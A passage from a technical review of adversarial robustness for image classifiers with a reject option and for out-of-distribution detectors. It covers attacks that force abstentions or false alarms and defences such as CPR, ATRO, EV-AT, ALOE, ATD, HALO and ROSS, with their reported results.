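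Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, found a much starker example in an existing defence, confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT; Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2020). CCAT trains a network to give adversarial examples low confidence and then rejects low-confidence inputs, which is meant to catch even attacks larger than those in training. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it rejected only 1.82% of unaltered test images. Against changes of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, its robust accuracy with detection (one minus the error) was 75.5%, while the other earlier defences in the comparison scored zero. But for 99.3% of the test images, Chen and colleagues could make CCAT abstain by changing each pixel by at most 0.02, a twentieth of that limit.

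### Charging more for rejecting smaller changes

Chen and colleagues propose to charge for each rejection according to the size of the change that caused it. They argue that a classifier should be able to label a slightly altered image, whereas rejection may be the best available response to a heavily altered one. A rejection loss ℓ(r) gives the charge, between 0 and 1, for rejecting an input that the attacker has changed by r. It never rises as r grows. They use two forms:

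- The step loss is 1 if r ≤ α₀ε and 0 otherwise, so rejections are free once the change exceeds a fraction α₀ of the budget.
- The ramp loss is (1 − r/ε)^t, which falls gradually from 1 to 0. A larger t makes it fall sooner.

The total robust loss is the average, over all inputs, of the largest loss an attacker can cause with a change within the budget. The loss is 1 for an accepted wrong answer, ℓ(r) for a rejection and 0 for a correct answer.

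Suppose that the budget is eight brightness steps and that the attacker needs a change of at least two steps to make the classifier reject a certain image, and can never get a wrong label accepted. The step loss for this image is 0 if α₀ is 0.1 and 1 if α₀ is 0.25. The ramp loss is 0.75 for t = 1, 0.56 for t = 2 and 0.32 for t = 4.

The right penalty for rejection depends on the application, so Chen and colleagues recommend reporting robustness as a curve, 1 − s(α), for α from 0 to 1. Here s(α) is the share of inputs on which an attacker can either get a wrong label accepted with a change of up to ε or force a rejection with a change of up to αε. At α = 0, s(α) is the robust error with detection. At α = 1, it is the ordinary robust error, which treats every rejection as a mistake. The difference between the curve's two ends is the share of inputs that count as robust at α = 0 only because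 rejecting altered inputs carries no penalty there.

The curve also gives the total robust loss for any charge that falls from 1 to 0 over the budget:

L = −∫₀¹ s(α) dℓ(αε)

For a step loss, this is s(α₀), the height of the error curve at α₀. For a ramp loss, it is a weighted average of the curve, t ∫₀¹ s(α)(1 − α)^(t−1) dα. A larger t gives more weight to small changes.

A rejection penalty that shrinks as the change to the input grows reflects what we can reasonably expect of the classifier better than it reflects the harm. If a car fails to read a stop sign, the consequences are the same whether the attacker used two brightness steps or eight. Likewise, an escalation from the industrial monitor takes the same amount of a planner's time however large the change was. The definition of total robust loss also allows a constant penalty, but Chen and colleagues' analysis and experiments concentrate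 on declining ones.

### What a rejection zone can achieve

Chen and colleagues prove that a suitable selective classifier exists whenever an ordinary one is robust enough. Their theorem concerns problems with two classes. Take any classifier f* without a reject option, and let f_δ be the same classifier except that it rejects every input within δε of the decision boundary, where δ is between 0 and 1. Then for every α,

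s(α) for f_δ ≤ the robust error of f* at budget ε′, where ε′ = max{(α + δ)ε, (1 − δ)ε}

The proof shows that whenever an attacker can make f_δ fail on an input, some change of at most ε′ to that input makes f* fail too. There are two kinds of failure to check.

1. The attacker forces a rejection with a change of at most αε. The altered input then lies within δε of the boundary, so the original lies within (α + δ)ε of it. A change of that size takes the original across.
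2. The attacker gets a wrong label accepted with a change of at most ε. Because f_δ accepts the altered input, that input must be more than δε past the boundary. Moving back by δε along the straight line to the original therefore gives a point that f* still mislabels, and this point is at most (1 − δ)ε from the original.

If f* mislabels the original input, it fails without any change to that input. Chen and colleagues also show that nobody can improve the bound in general, because some data sets contain points with different labels too close together for any classifier to protect both. With α = 0 and δ = 1/2, the theorem becomes an earlier result by Florian Tramèr, discussed below.

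In the paper's example, f* labels every unaltered input correctly and every input lies at least 3ε/4 from the boundary. If the budget ε is eight brightness steps, that distance is at least six steps. With δ = 1/4, f_δ rejects everything within two steps of the boundary, so an attacker needs a change of at least four steps to force a rejection and more than eight to get a wrong answer accepted. So s(α) is zero for all α up to 1/2, and the total robust loss is zero for any step loss that falls to zero at or before half the budget. The loss of f* is the share of inputs between six and eight steps from the boundary, which could be large.

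The same setting also shows the downside of the rejection zone. The table gives the worst outcome that an attacker with eight steps can force on an input, depending on the input's distance from the boundary.

| Distance from the boundary | Without a reject option | With a two-step rejection zone |
|---|---|---|
| under 6 steps | wrong answer | wrong answer, accepted |
| 6 to 8 steps | wrong answer | abstention, after a change of 4 to 6 steps |
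| 8 to 10 steps | nothing | abstention, after a change of 6 to 8 steps |
| over 10 steps | nothing | nothing |

The zone turns the wrong answers in the second row into abstentions, but it also lets an attacker force abstentions on inputs in the third row, which were safe before. Chen and colleagues assign little or no loss to those new abstentions. If each abstention adds a constant loss c, the rejection zone lowers the total loss only when c(A + B) is less than A, where A and B are the shares of inputs in the second and third rows. At c = 0.3, this requires B to be less than about 2.3 times A. Whether a reject option reduces the harm therefore depends on where the data lie as well as on c.

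### Rejecting inputs whose label is unstable

Chen and colleagues turn f_δ into a practical defence called consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR). It starts from a network trained with ordinary adversarial training or TRADES, and handles each incoming input, altered or not, as follows:

1. Record the network's label for the input.
2. Run PGD from the input for a fixed number of steps, moving away from that label but staying within a small distance called the consistency radius.
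3. If the label at the end differs from the recorded one, reject the input. Otherwise, return the label.

This is nearly the same rule as Laidlaw and Feizi's distance method, with the consistency radius corresponding to δε. Chen and colleagues set the radius so that CPR rejects about 1% of correctly classified validation images on MNIST and 5% on CIFAR-10. The radius was 0.1 on MNIST, a third of the attacker's budget in training, and 0.0055 on CIFAR-10, which is about 1.4 brightness steps compared with a budget of eight.

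The theorem assumes that f_δ has access to each input's exact distance to the boundary, but PGD can miss a nearby point with a different label, so any robustness CPR has must be tested. To test it, Chen and colleagues designed attacks that took the defence into account, including some meant only to cause a rejection.

The simplest of these, the low-confidence inner attack, searches for an altered image on which the network's highest class probability is as low as possible, without accounting for the consistency check. If the network is barely confident in its label, the check's own PGD steps should easily change that label, causing CPR to reject the image. A second attack lowers the confidence at both the altered image and the point where the check ends. A third searches for a class that is probable at the altered image but improbable at the end of the check. Other attacks search for accepted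 errors, for instance by making the network confident in the same wrong label at both points.

Some of these attacks need gradients through the check, but the check is itself a PGD run and has no usable derivative. Chen and colleagues ran the check without approximation when evaluating an altered image, but computed gradients as though the check left the image unchanged. They ran each attack for 200 steps from several starting points and with several step sizes, and counted the classifier as failing on an image if any attempt succeeded.

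Of the three attacks, only the low-confidence attack ignored the check, much as ACE's softmax attacks ignored the score in use. It was still the most effective at forcing rejections on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers (SVHN). On MNIST, the second attack was the most effective when the network came from ordinary adversarial training, and the third was the most effective when it came from TRADES.

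### How well CPR holds up

The table gives the total robust loss for three defences. AT is ordinary adversarial training, and "threshold" means the system rejects inputs with a low softmax score. For each data set, training used the smaller budget.

| Data and budget | Defence | Step loss, α₀ = 0 | Step loss, α₀ = 0.05 | Ramp loss, t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | AT + threshold | 0.084 | 0.085 | 0.117 |
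| | CCAT | 0.168 | 0.926 | 0.972 |
| | AT + CPR | 0.039 | 0.039 | 0.295 |
| MNIST, 0.4 | AT + threshold | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| | CCAT | 0.245 | 0.994 | 0.977 |
| | AT + CPR | 0.096 | 0.097 | 0.340 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AT + threshold | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.515 |
| | CCAT | 0.723 | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| | AT + CPR | 0.433 | 0.433 | 0.464 |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | AT + threshold | 0.895 | 0.895 | 0.895 |
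| | CCAT | 0.912 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| | AT + CPR | 0.829 | 0.829 | 0.849 |

On MNIST with a perturbation budget of 0.4, penalizing rejections caused by changes of up to 5% of the budget raises CCAT's loss from 0.245 to 0.994 and hardly affects CPR's. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, a change of 5% of the budget is less than half a brightness step, yet it was enough to defeat CCAT on every test image. Saving the image would round away a change that small, but with a budget of 16/255, 5% is 0.8 of a step, which can survive rounding.

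The first two columns are a less severe test of CPR than they may seem. On CIFAR-10 the largest α₀ that Chen and colleagues tried was 0.2, so at 8/255 the step loss never penalized a rejection that took more than 1.6 brightness steps to force. The ramp loss also penalizes rejections that require larger changes, and under it CPR did much worse on MNIST than a plain threshold at the training budget (0.295 against 0.117).

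The next table shows the two ends of the robustness curve, giving the share of images that remain robust at the training budget. The figures in the last column are upper limits because each comes from only the most effective rejection attack, and combining attacks could lower them but not raise them.

| Data | Base training | No reject option | CPR, forced rejections free | CPR, forced rejections count as failures |
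|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | AT | 84.7% | 96.1% | at most 12.3% |
| MNIST | TRADES | 89.3% | 95.8% | at most 0.4% |
| SVHN | AT | 45.1% | 55.8% | at most 42.6% |
| SVHN | TRADES | 52.0% | 62.0% | at most 51.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | AT | 47.6% | 56.7% | at most 44.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 48.7% | 57.1% | at most 45.9% |

With AT on MNIST, CPR raises robustness from 84.7% to 96.1% if forced rejections don't count as errors, but lowers it to 12.3% or less if they do. An attacker using the full budget could make it abstain on at least 83.8% of the digits, most of which the same network would have labelled correctly without the reject option. On CIFAR-10, CPR gains nine points if forced rejections don't count as errors and loses at least three if they do. The consistency radius is a much smaller fraction of the budget there, so fewer previously safe images become vulnerable to forced abstention.

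Even when rejecting perturbed images carries no penalty, AT with CPR fails on 43% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, and TRADES with CPR does only slightly better (42.9%). Nearly half of the failures of AT with CPR occur without an attack, since it rejects 9.6% of unaltered images and labels 89.1% of the rest correctly, failing on about 20% overall. The other failures are wrong answers that an attacker can get accepted. At 16/255, the failure rate rises to 83% for AT with CPR and 78% for TRADES with CPR.

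Chen and colleagues found that with a larger consistency radius, CPR accepted fewer errors but rejected more inputs, both altered and unaltered. The check also takes a lot of computation, since each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network. On CIFAR-10, each input needs ten forward and ten backward passes for these steps, plus two ordinary passes.

### A fixed price for every rejection

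A designer can also give every rejection the same penalty, whatever caused it. *ATRO* (adversarial training with a rejection option; Kato, Cui and Fukuhara, 2020) does this, training a classifier together with a separate rejection function. For each training input, it uses the highest loss that an attacker can cause within the budget, where the loss is 1 for an accepted wrong answer and c for a rejection. In a two-class problem, c has to lie between 0 and 1/2, because at 0 the classifier could reject everything without penalty, and at 1/2 guessing would have no higher an expected loss than rejecting. ATRO's loss penalizes the rejection of altered inputs, although Chen and colleagues list it among the methods that don't.

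Kato and colleagues tested a version with c = 0.3 on the two-class task of recognising aeroplanes in CIFAR-10. Under attack at 8/255, the adversarially trained model had an error rate of 16.7%, compared with 32.7% for the same kind of model without adversarial training, and both rejected about 4% of the images. Another version builds on SelectiveNet and penalises coverage below a target instead of applying a fixed penalty to each rejection. Ordinary SelectiveNet rejected 22.8% of CIFAR-10 images without an attack and 49.3% under attack at 8/255. After adversarial training those figures were 20.8% and 28.3%, so attacks caused far fewer additional rejections. However, the attacks were designed to produce wrong labels, and one designed to cause rejections would probably have caused more.

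Penalising forced rejections also makes the loss harder to train on. The true loss jumps between 0, c and 1, so training needs a smoother substitute, called a surrogate. A surrogate is calibrated if minimising it also minimises the true loss. Surrogates are usually convex because any minimum of a convex function is its lowest. In *Towards Calibrated Losses for Adversarial Robust Reject Option Classification*, Shah, Chaudhari and Manwani (2024) prove that, for linear classifiers, no differentiable convex surrogate is calibrated when the loss penalises forced rejections.

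The difficulty comes from a gap between the scores that are safe for rejecting and those that are safe for answering. When the classifier should reject, its best score is close to zero, where an attacker can't push it out of the rejection zone. The best score for answering lies outside that zone by at least as much as the attacker can shift it. As one class becomes more probable, the best score therefore has to jump across the gap, but the minimum of a smooth convex surrogate lands inside it.

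Shah and colleagues also rule out a family of surrogates that works in adversarial training without a reject option. Their expected loss is lowest at extreme scores, so minimising it never yields the scores near zero at which the classifier would reject.

Shah and colleagues seem to be wrong to place the jump just above a 50% probability for the likelier class. If rejecting incurs a loss of 0.2 and that class has a probability of 60%, answering incurs an expected loss of 0.4, so the classifier should still reject. With that rejection loss, the jump should be at 80%. A smooth convex surrogate fails there for the same reason, so the negative result still holds.

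They suggest two non-convex surrogates, but only conjecture that these are calibrated, and they tested them on synthetic two-dimensional data. In two of the settings, the trained classifier rejected every point, so its loss on each was exactly the rejection penalty, 0.2 or 0.3. Such a classifier is useless because it never answers, which also means an attacker has no correct answers to turn into rejections.

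### Training the uncertainty along with the label

The methods above adjust the reject decision or the penalty for rejecting. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, July 2026) introduces evidential adversarial training (EV-AT), which instead tries to keep the uncertainty score steady under attack. Its stated aim covers forced abstention, since an altered image should stay accepted if its label stays the same and become more uncertain if the label changes.

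EV-AT uses a Dirichlet-based model, like those whose uncertainty Kopetzki and colleagues attacked. For each class c, the network outputs an amount of evidence, and adding one gives a parameter a_c. The probability of the class is a_c divided by the sum of all the parameters. The system rejects an input if the entropy of these probabilities exceeds a threshold. Each round of training has two parts:

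1. PGD searches within the budget for the altered image that most changes the values log a_c, whether or not the label changes.
2. The network's weights move so as to fit the correct label on the unaltered image and to shrink the change that PGD found. A weight β balances the two aims.

Working with logarithms controls the probabilities directly, because if no log a_c changes by more than ρ, each class probability changes by a factor of at most e^(2ρ). With ρ = 0.05, a probability of 90% can't fall below 81%. If an attack moves the entropy by less than its distance from the threshold, the decision to answer or reject stays the same. Training makes such changes smaller on average, but it doesn't guarantee any particular ρ for a new image.

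TRADES already penalises shifts in the output probabilities. EV-AT also penalises shifts in the total evidence, which can change while the probabilities stay the same. EV-AT differs more from CARL, because CARL's loss on an altered image is low if the network abstains, whereas EV-AT's loss rises if the evidence for a correct label falls.

Sournac and colleagues compared EV-AT with six existing adversarial training methods, using the same networks, training budgets and image augmentations. They measured the quality of the uncertainty estimates with the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve (AUGRC). At each level of coverage, the generalised risk is the share of all inputs that the system accepts and gets wrong. The AUGRC averages this over all levels, so lower is better.

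They found that robust accuracy and useful uncertainty were only weakly correlated. On average across unaltered and attacked CIFAR-10 images, the recent method IKL-AT was more accurate than plain adversarial training (69.9% against 68.1%), but its AUGRC was slightly worse (8.00 against 7.85). TRADES-AWP, which combines TRADES with small adversarial changes to the network's weights, offered the best balance among the existing methods, with 70.29% accuracy and an AUGRC of 7.68. EV-AT was better on both measures, with 71.84% and 6.52.

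Part of any improvement in AUGRC comes from making fewer mistakes. If a classifier gets a share e of the inputs wrong, its AUGRC is at least e²/2, even with a perfect ranking that accepts every correct answer before any wrong one. The table compares this minimum with the scores reported on attacked CIFAR-10 images for classifiers trained with the basic form of image augmentation. The AUGRC is multiplied by 100.

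| Training method | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, attacked | AUGRC, attacked | Minimum AUGRC at that accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 85.1% | 51.6% | 12.32 | 11.70 |
| TRADES-AWP | 84.9% | 55.9% | 11.26 | 9.75 |
| IKL-AT | 85.0% | 56.2% | 11.27 | 9.60 |
| EV-AT | 88.2% | 55.4% | 10.70 | 9.95 |

Plain adversarial training comes within 0.62 of its minimum and EV-AT within 0.75, while the other two are at least 1.5 above theirs. So EV-AT ranks its answers about as well as plain adversarial training does. Its accuracy under attack is close to that of the most robust methods but doesn't exceed it in this setting. Its advantage in average accuracy comes from the unaltered images.

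The remaining ranking errors still limit coverage in practice. With another form of augmentation, an operator who accepted a selective risk of 5% on attacked images could have classified only 26% of them with TRADES-AWP and 23% with IKL-AT. EV-AT raised that coverage.

Sournac and colleagues also tested the method without the term that keeps the evidence steady, and average accuracy fell from 71.5% to 20.1%. Replacing the special attack on the evidence with ordinary label-changing attacks during training made little difference. Accuracy was 71.3%, and the AUGRC improved slightly, from 6.67 to 6.38.

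Their tests used PGD and AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. Both search for inputs that the classifier mislabels. Unlike the underconfidence attack, neither is designed to make a correctly labelled image look uncertain, so the scores do not measure how often an attacker could make EV-AT abstain at a fixed threshold.

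## Making novelty detectors flag ordinary inputs, and training them not to

An attacker can force a false alarm by lowering an OOD detector's familiarity score without changing the classifier's label. Chen and colleagues call this an inlier attack in their 2020 paper on OOD detection. They describe one version for detectors that use the softmax output and another for those that use the Mahalanobis score.

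### Lowering the familiarity score

The attack on a softmax-based score such as MSP uses PGD to push the network's output towards the uniform distribution. Each step lowers the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the output, −(1/K) Σ log pᵢ, where K is the number of classes and pᵢ is the probability of class i. The cross-entropy is lowest when all the probabilities are equal. With ten classes, an output of 91% for one class and 1% for each of the others has a cross-entropy of 4.15, while the uniform output has 2.30. The attack does not use the true label. To cause a missed detection, in which a novel image passes as familiar, the attacker does the opposite and raises the probability of one class well above the others.

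The Mahalanobis detector first computes a score M_ℓ(x) at each layer ℓ of the network, which is higher the closer the image's features lie to a class centre. It then combines the scores into a probability that the image is in-distribution:

p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Σ α_ℓ M_ℓ(x) + b)))

The weights α_ℓ and the constant b come from a logistic regression on familiar and unfamiliar images. The attack again uses PGD, but each step now lowers p(x), which moves the features away from the class centres in the most heavily weighted layers.

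A perturbation that changes the label is a poor substitute for either attack. Chen and colleagues altered CIFAR-10 images with ordinary label-changing PGD at a budget of 1/255 and tested them on detectors set to flag 5% of unaltered images. A detector using Outlier Exposure, which trains the network to give a uniform output on extra images from outside its classes, flagged only 12.22% of the altered images, although the same kind of attack cut its network's accuracy from 94.6% to 28.9%. ODIN flagged 4.0%, fewer than it flags without an attack, and MSP flagged only 0.06% on CIFAR-100. This is probably because an attack on the label tends to leave the network confident in a wrong class, and these detectors classify inputs as familiar when the network is confident.

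Azizmalayeri and colleagues ran both kinds of attack on OSAD, a defence that adds noise-removing layers to an adversarially trained network. With a budget of 8/255, the detector's AUROC was 81.3% under the attack on the label and 54.4% under the attack on the detector. The attack on the detector left 77.7% of the labels correct, so the classifier could still have handled most of the images pushed towards rejection. OSAD's designers had tested the detector only with attacks on the label, which made it look much more robust than it was.

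Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag an altered ordinary image. Karunanayake and colleagues define a robust OOD detector as one whose output stays the same under every change within the budget, so an altered stop sign still counts as in-distribution. Their survey also covers methods that try to detect adversarial examples and novel inputs together, for which flagging the altered sign is a success. Flagging it makes sense if the classifier would misread the sign. But if such a method worked perfectly, an attacker could force an abstention on any image by altering it detectably.

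### Two meanings of "false positive"

Many papers on OOD detection treat in-distribution inputs as the positive class, so a false positive is a novel input that the detector accepts, rather than a false alarm, as it usually is elsewhere. Chen and colleagues' main measure, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, is the share of novel images that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ordinary ones. That threshold fixes the false alarm rate at 5%, so the result doesn't include it.

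By this measure, attacks at 1/255 raised the false positive rate of Outlier Exposure on CIFAR-10 from 4.47% to 99.99%. Chen and colleagues altered both the ordinary and the novel images, so the 99.99% rate reflects both forced false alarms and missed detections.

The measure can also make forced false alarms look like missed detections. Suppose every ordinary image scores 0.9, every novel image scores 0.3, and the threshold is 0.8. An attacker lowers the ordinary images' scores to 0.2 and leaves the novel images unchanged. If the operator keeps the threshold at 0.8, the system now rejects every ordinary image and still accepts no novel ones. But the measure sets the threshold so that 95% of ordinary images pass. This lowers it to 0.2, where every novel image passes too, and the false positive rate rises from 0% to 100%.

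AUROC does not depend on which class is called positive. If the researchers alter only one kind of image at a time, they can also tell which attack lowered the score.

### Protection in one direction only

*HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) ran the two attacks separately and together on seven training methods. It used 40 steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255 and adapted the attack to each detector's score. The table gives the AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 images, which the networks were trained on, from CIFAR-100 images, which are novel but look similar.

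| Training method | Images attacked in training | No attack | Forced false alarms | Missed detections | Both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier Exposure | none | 90.63% | 0.37% | 0.18% | 0.01% |
| ATOM | outliers | 91.39% | 3.33% | 49.76% | 0.11% |
| TRADES | ordinary | 71.74% | 57.33% | 58.60% | 44.45% |
| OSAD | ordinary | 74.54% | 51.77% | 54.86% | 33.23% |
| ALOE | ordinary and outliers | 73.78% | 50.80% | 53.70% | 31.93% |
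| ATD | ordinary and outliers | 80.11% | 53.64% | 60.49% | 34.95% |
| HALO | ordinary and outliers | 83.44% | 66.86% | 67.51% | 48.85% |

Altering CIFAR-10 images only to force false alarms cut Outlier Exposure's AUROC from 90.63% to 0.37%. The detector rated almost every altered image as less familiar than almost every CIFAR-100 image.

ATOM, which has one extra output class for novel inputs, did barely better. It trains on outliers and attacks some of them to push them towards the detector's boundary, but never attacks the ordinary images. Averaged over six sets of novel images, its AUROC was 64.6% when the attacker altered the novel images and 9.5% when the attacker altered the ordinary ones. Azizmalayeri and colleagues found a similar gap with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, where ATOM's AUROC was 72.8% under attacks meant to cause missed detections and 8.9% under attacks meant to force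 false alarms.

A toy experiment by Lyons Keenan and colleagues shows how this can happen. They placed two known classes and two groups of outliers in separate squares on a plane, and let the attacker move any point by up to 1.5 units along each axis. They then trained the same small network in four ways:

- Without attacks, the network separated all the unaltered points, but an attacker could push some of them across the boundary.
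- With attacks on the known classes only, it handled every altered point from those classes correctly but accepted some altered outliers as familiar.
- With attacks on the outliers only, it detected every altered outlier but was open to forced false alarms.
- With attacks on both, it made no mistakes on any point an attacker could reach.

The distances in the experiment explain the results. Each group of outliers lies four units from the nearest known class. The detector's boundary between them has to stay at least 1.5 units from the known class to rule out forced false alarms, and at least 1.5 units from the outliers to rule out missed detections, which leaves a strip only one unit wide. Training on attacked outliers pushes the boundary away from the outliers, but nothing in the loss stops it from ending up right next to the known class.

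If the two groups were less than three units apart, twice the attacker's budget, no boundary could protect both. Azizmalayeri and colleagues saw signs of this conflict in their own toy example. When they attacked only the outliers in training, the boundary moved closer to the ordinary points on the outliers' side, which made it easier to force false alarms there.

Results on real images don't match the toy experiment exactly. TRADES trains only on attacked ordinary images, with no outliers, yet its AUROC fell by about the same amount whether ordinary or novel images were attacked. Training on altered ordinary images may make the network's output steadier in general, including on novel images that resemble them. ATOM attacks only the outliers during training, and its results show no such benefit for ordinary images.

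### Training against both attacks

Chen and colleagues' defence, ALOE (adversarial learning with inlier and outlier exposure), extends Outlier Exposure by attacking both kinds of training image. It minimises

average over ordinary images of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of −log p_y(x + δ) ] + λ · average over outliers of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of CE(p(x + δ), U) ]

Here p_y is the probability of the correct label, U is the uniform distribution, and CE is the cross-entropy that the inlier attack lowers. The weight λ was 0.5 in the experiments.

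The ordinary-image term guards against forced false alarms. If the correct class keeps a probability of at least θ under even the worst change within the budget, the highest output probability is also at least θ, so an MSP detector with that threshold accepts the image. The outlier term guards against missed detections by keeping the output close to uniform on altered outliers.

At an attack budget of 1/255, ALOE seemed to offer protection with almost no drop in performance on unattacked images. Under both kinds of attack at once on the CIFAR-10 test, its AUROC was 91.3%, compared with 25.1% for Outlier Exposure. Without an attack, the two were nearly equal (98.3% and 98.5%), and ALOE's classifier was less accurate by under one percentage point. Both terms of the training loss helped. Training on attacked ordinary images alone gave an AUROC of 66.7% under attack, and adding unaltered outliers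 raised it to 78.4%.

ALOE protects much less at 8/255. In the table above, its AUROC under forced false alarms is 50.80%, no better than guessing, and it also loses much of its performance without an attack. Azizmalayeri and colleagues got a better result with eight other sets of novel images, with an AUROC of 84.3% without an attack and 66.4% under forced false alarms.

Their own method, ATD (adversarially trained discriminator), separates detection from classification. An adversarially trained classifier first turns each image into a list of features. A second network, the discriminator, then estimates from those features whether the image is ordinary. It is trained to tell ordinary images from real outliers even when both have been altered to mislead it as much as possible. It is also trained to reject artificial features produced by a generator, which is itself trained to fool the discriminator.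 These artificial features stand in for kinds of novel image missing from the training set.

Most of ATD's resistance to forced false alarms comes from its robust features. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues used features from an ordinary network instead, the AUROC under this attack dropped from 83.7% to 26.3%. When they kept the robust features but trained the discriminator without attacks, the AUROC dropped only to 74.1%.

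The 83.7% is an average over eight sets of novel images. In Lyons Keenan and colleagues' comparison, ATD averaged 66.1% over six sets. Part of the difference comes from training data, because the original ATD used a feature network trained on extra images. With extra images, ATD's average over the same six sets rose to 75.1%.

HALO (helper-based adversarial OOD detection) trains a single network for classification and detection. Its loss for an ordinary image x with label y is

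CE(f(x), y) + β₁ · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL(f(x), f(x + δ)) + γ · CE(f(x̃), ỹ)

and its loss for an outlier is

KL(f(x), U) + β₂ · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL(f(x), f(x + δ))

Here f(x) is the network's set of class probabilities, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ. Training minimises the average loss on ordinary images plus η times the average loss on outliers. The terms do the following:

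- CE(f(x), y) fits the correct label on the unaltered image, which also makes the network confident there.
- The β₁ term, taken from TRADES, penalises the largest shift in the output that an attacker can cause on an ordinary image. Since the output there is confident, the worst shift usually lowers the confidence, so this term guards against forced false alarms.
- The γ term is the "helper". It doubles the attacker's perturbation, giving x̃ = x + 2δ, and takes the label ỹ that an ordinary, non-robust network gives to x + δ. The network is thus free to change its answer beyond the budget. Adversarial training tends to keep answers fixed over a wider area than it needs to, which lowers clean accuracy.
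- KL(f(x), U) makes the output on unaltered outliers uniform.
- The β₂ term keeps the output steady when an attacker alters an outlier, which guards against missed detections.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues set η to 2, both β weights to 3 and γ to 0.5. Their detector uses GEN, a score based on generalised entropy. The β terms keep the whole output steady, which is stricter than necessary because the detector depends only on how spread out the probabilities are.

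To see which terms matter, they compared versions of the method that had about the same accuracy against label-changing attacks. Under attacks meant to force false alarms, the average AUROC was 57.6% for TRADES, 75.7% with the outlier terms added, and 77.6% with the helper as well.

The outlier terms bring the largest gain, even though the attacker in this test alters only ordinary images. They lower the scores of the novel images, so an altered ordinary image can lose more confidence before it ranks below them. An operator can then lower the threshold to reduce forced false alarms. The lower novel scores wouldn't by themselves reduce false alarms at the usual threshold, which passes 95% of unaltered ordinary images, because novel images aren't used to set it.

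A designer who worries more about false alarms could raise β₁ relative to β₂, but this made little difference. The setting that worked best against forced false alarms had an average AUROC of 78.0%, compared with 77.6% for equal weights. More extreme settings did worse.

### What protection costs

HALO had the highest AUROC under forced false alarms on five of the six sets of novel images. On the sixth, MNIST, ATD reached 96.6% and HALO 82.4%. Averaged over all six sets, HALO's AUROC under forced false alarms was 77.8%, compared with 3.0% for Outlier Exposure. But Outlier Exposure would be better for a system that is never attacked. Its clean AUROC on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 was 90.63%, compared with 83.44% for HALO, and its clean average over all six sets was 96.6%, compared with 91.1% for HALO.

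The classifier also becomes less accurate. HALO labelled 84.2% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 94.1% for Chen and colleagues' ordinary network, which had a different architecture. HALO's additional mistakes on unaltered images therefore offset some of the correct answers it saves from false alarms.

The remaining risk is also substantial. Under forced false alarms, an AUROC of 66.86% means that in about a third of pairs, the detector still rates the altered CIFAR-10 image as less familiar than the unaltered CIFAR-100 image. Switching to another score doesn't help much. With the same HALO training, the average over the six sets was 76.8% for MSP, 78.2% for both the energy score and GEN, and 69.7% for a variant of the Mahalanobis score.

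How much training achieves depends heavily on the images. For German traffic signs, with photographs of textures as the novel input, forced false alarms lowered the AUROC as follows:

| Training method | No attack | Forced false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier Exposure | 98.76% | 4.75% |
| TRADES | 93.79% | 82.74% |
| ALOE | 91.50% | 77.61% |
| ATD | 97.93% | 92.23% |
| HALO | 99.75% | 98.32% |

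Here HALO beats Outlier Exposure even without an attack. But road signs look very different from close-up textures, which leaves plenty of room for a boundary far from both. Road signs from another country would be a harder test.

Results were much worse with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data. HALO's average AUROC over five novel sets fell from 77.6% without an attack to 52.3% under attacks designed to force false alarms, little better than guessing. With Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the average was similar (52.4%), although the attack budget was only 2/255.

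The number of classes explains only part of this. When they trained HALO on just 25 of the CIFAR-100 classes, its average under forced false alarms rose to 57.8%, still far below the CIFAR-10 result. They suspect that the size or variety of the data matters more, but have not confirmed it.

HALO's results do not seem to be due to a weak attack. Increasing PGD from 40 to 120 steps lowered the average AUROC by only 0.03 points. Attacks without access to HALO's gradients did less damage than direct ones, whereas they often do more damage to a defence that works only by making its gradients useless to an attacker. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, with MSP as the score, a direct attack on ordinary images lowered the AUROC from 85.7% to 66.0%. Perturbations computed on ATD lowered it to 78.3%, and a random search (Square Attack) lowered it to 77.4%.

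### Smoothing the score without retraining

Adversarial training isn't an option for an operator who can't retrain the network. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, propose a method called ROSS that changes only how the detector computes its score. For each input, it works as follows:

1. Make 25 copies of the image and add random noise to each. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, about 25 brightness steps.
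2. Compute an existing familiarity score, such as GEN, for every copy.
3. Take the median of the 25 scores, S_med, and their median absolute deviation, σ_med, which measures how much they vary.
4. If S_med is above a threshold S₉₅, add a bonus for stability.

The threshold S₉₅ is the value that 95% of ordinary validation images exceed. The final score is

S = min(S₉₅, S_med) + max(0, S_med − S₉₅) · (1 + λ/σ_med)

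with λ = 0.05. The bonus rests on the idea that the score of a familiar image changes little under noise, while that of a novel image jumps around.

Stoica and colleagues tested both directions separately on CIFAR-10, using the same six sets of novel images as Lyons Keenan and colleagues. The table gives the average AUROC under forced false alarms. PRO, an earlier method, perturbs each input to lower its score before testing it for novelty. fDBD estimates each input's distance from the classifier's decision boundaries.

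| Detector | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 68.4% | 48.7% | 27.9% |
| GEN | 72.0% | 52.4% | 26.0% |
| ODIN | 69.1% | 50.4% | 24.8% |
| fDBD | 76.2% | 58.9% | 35.5% |
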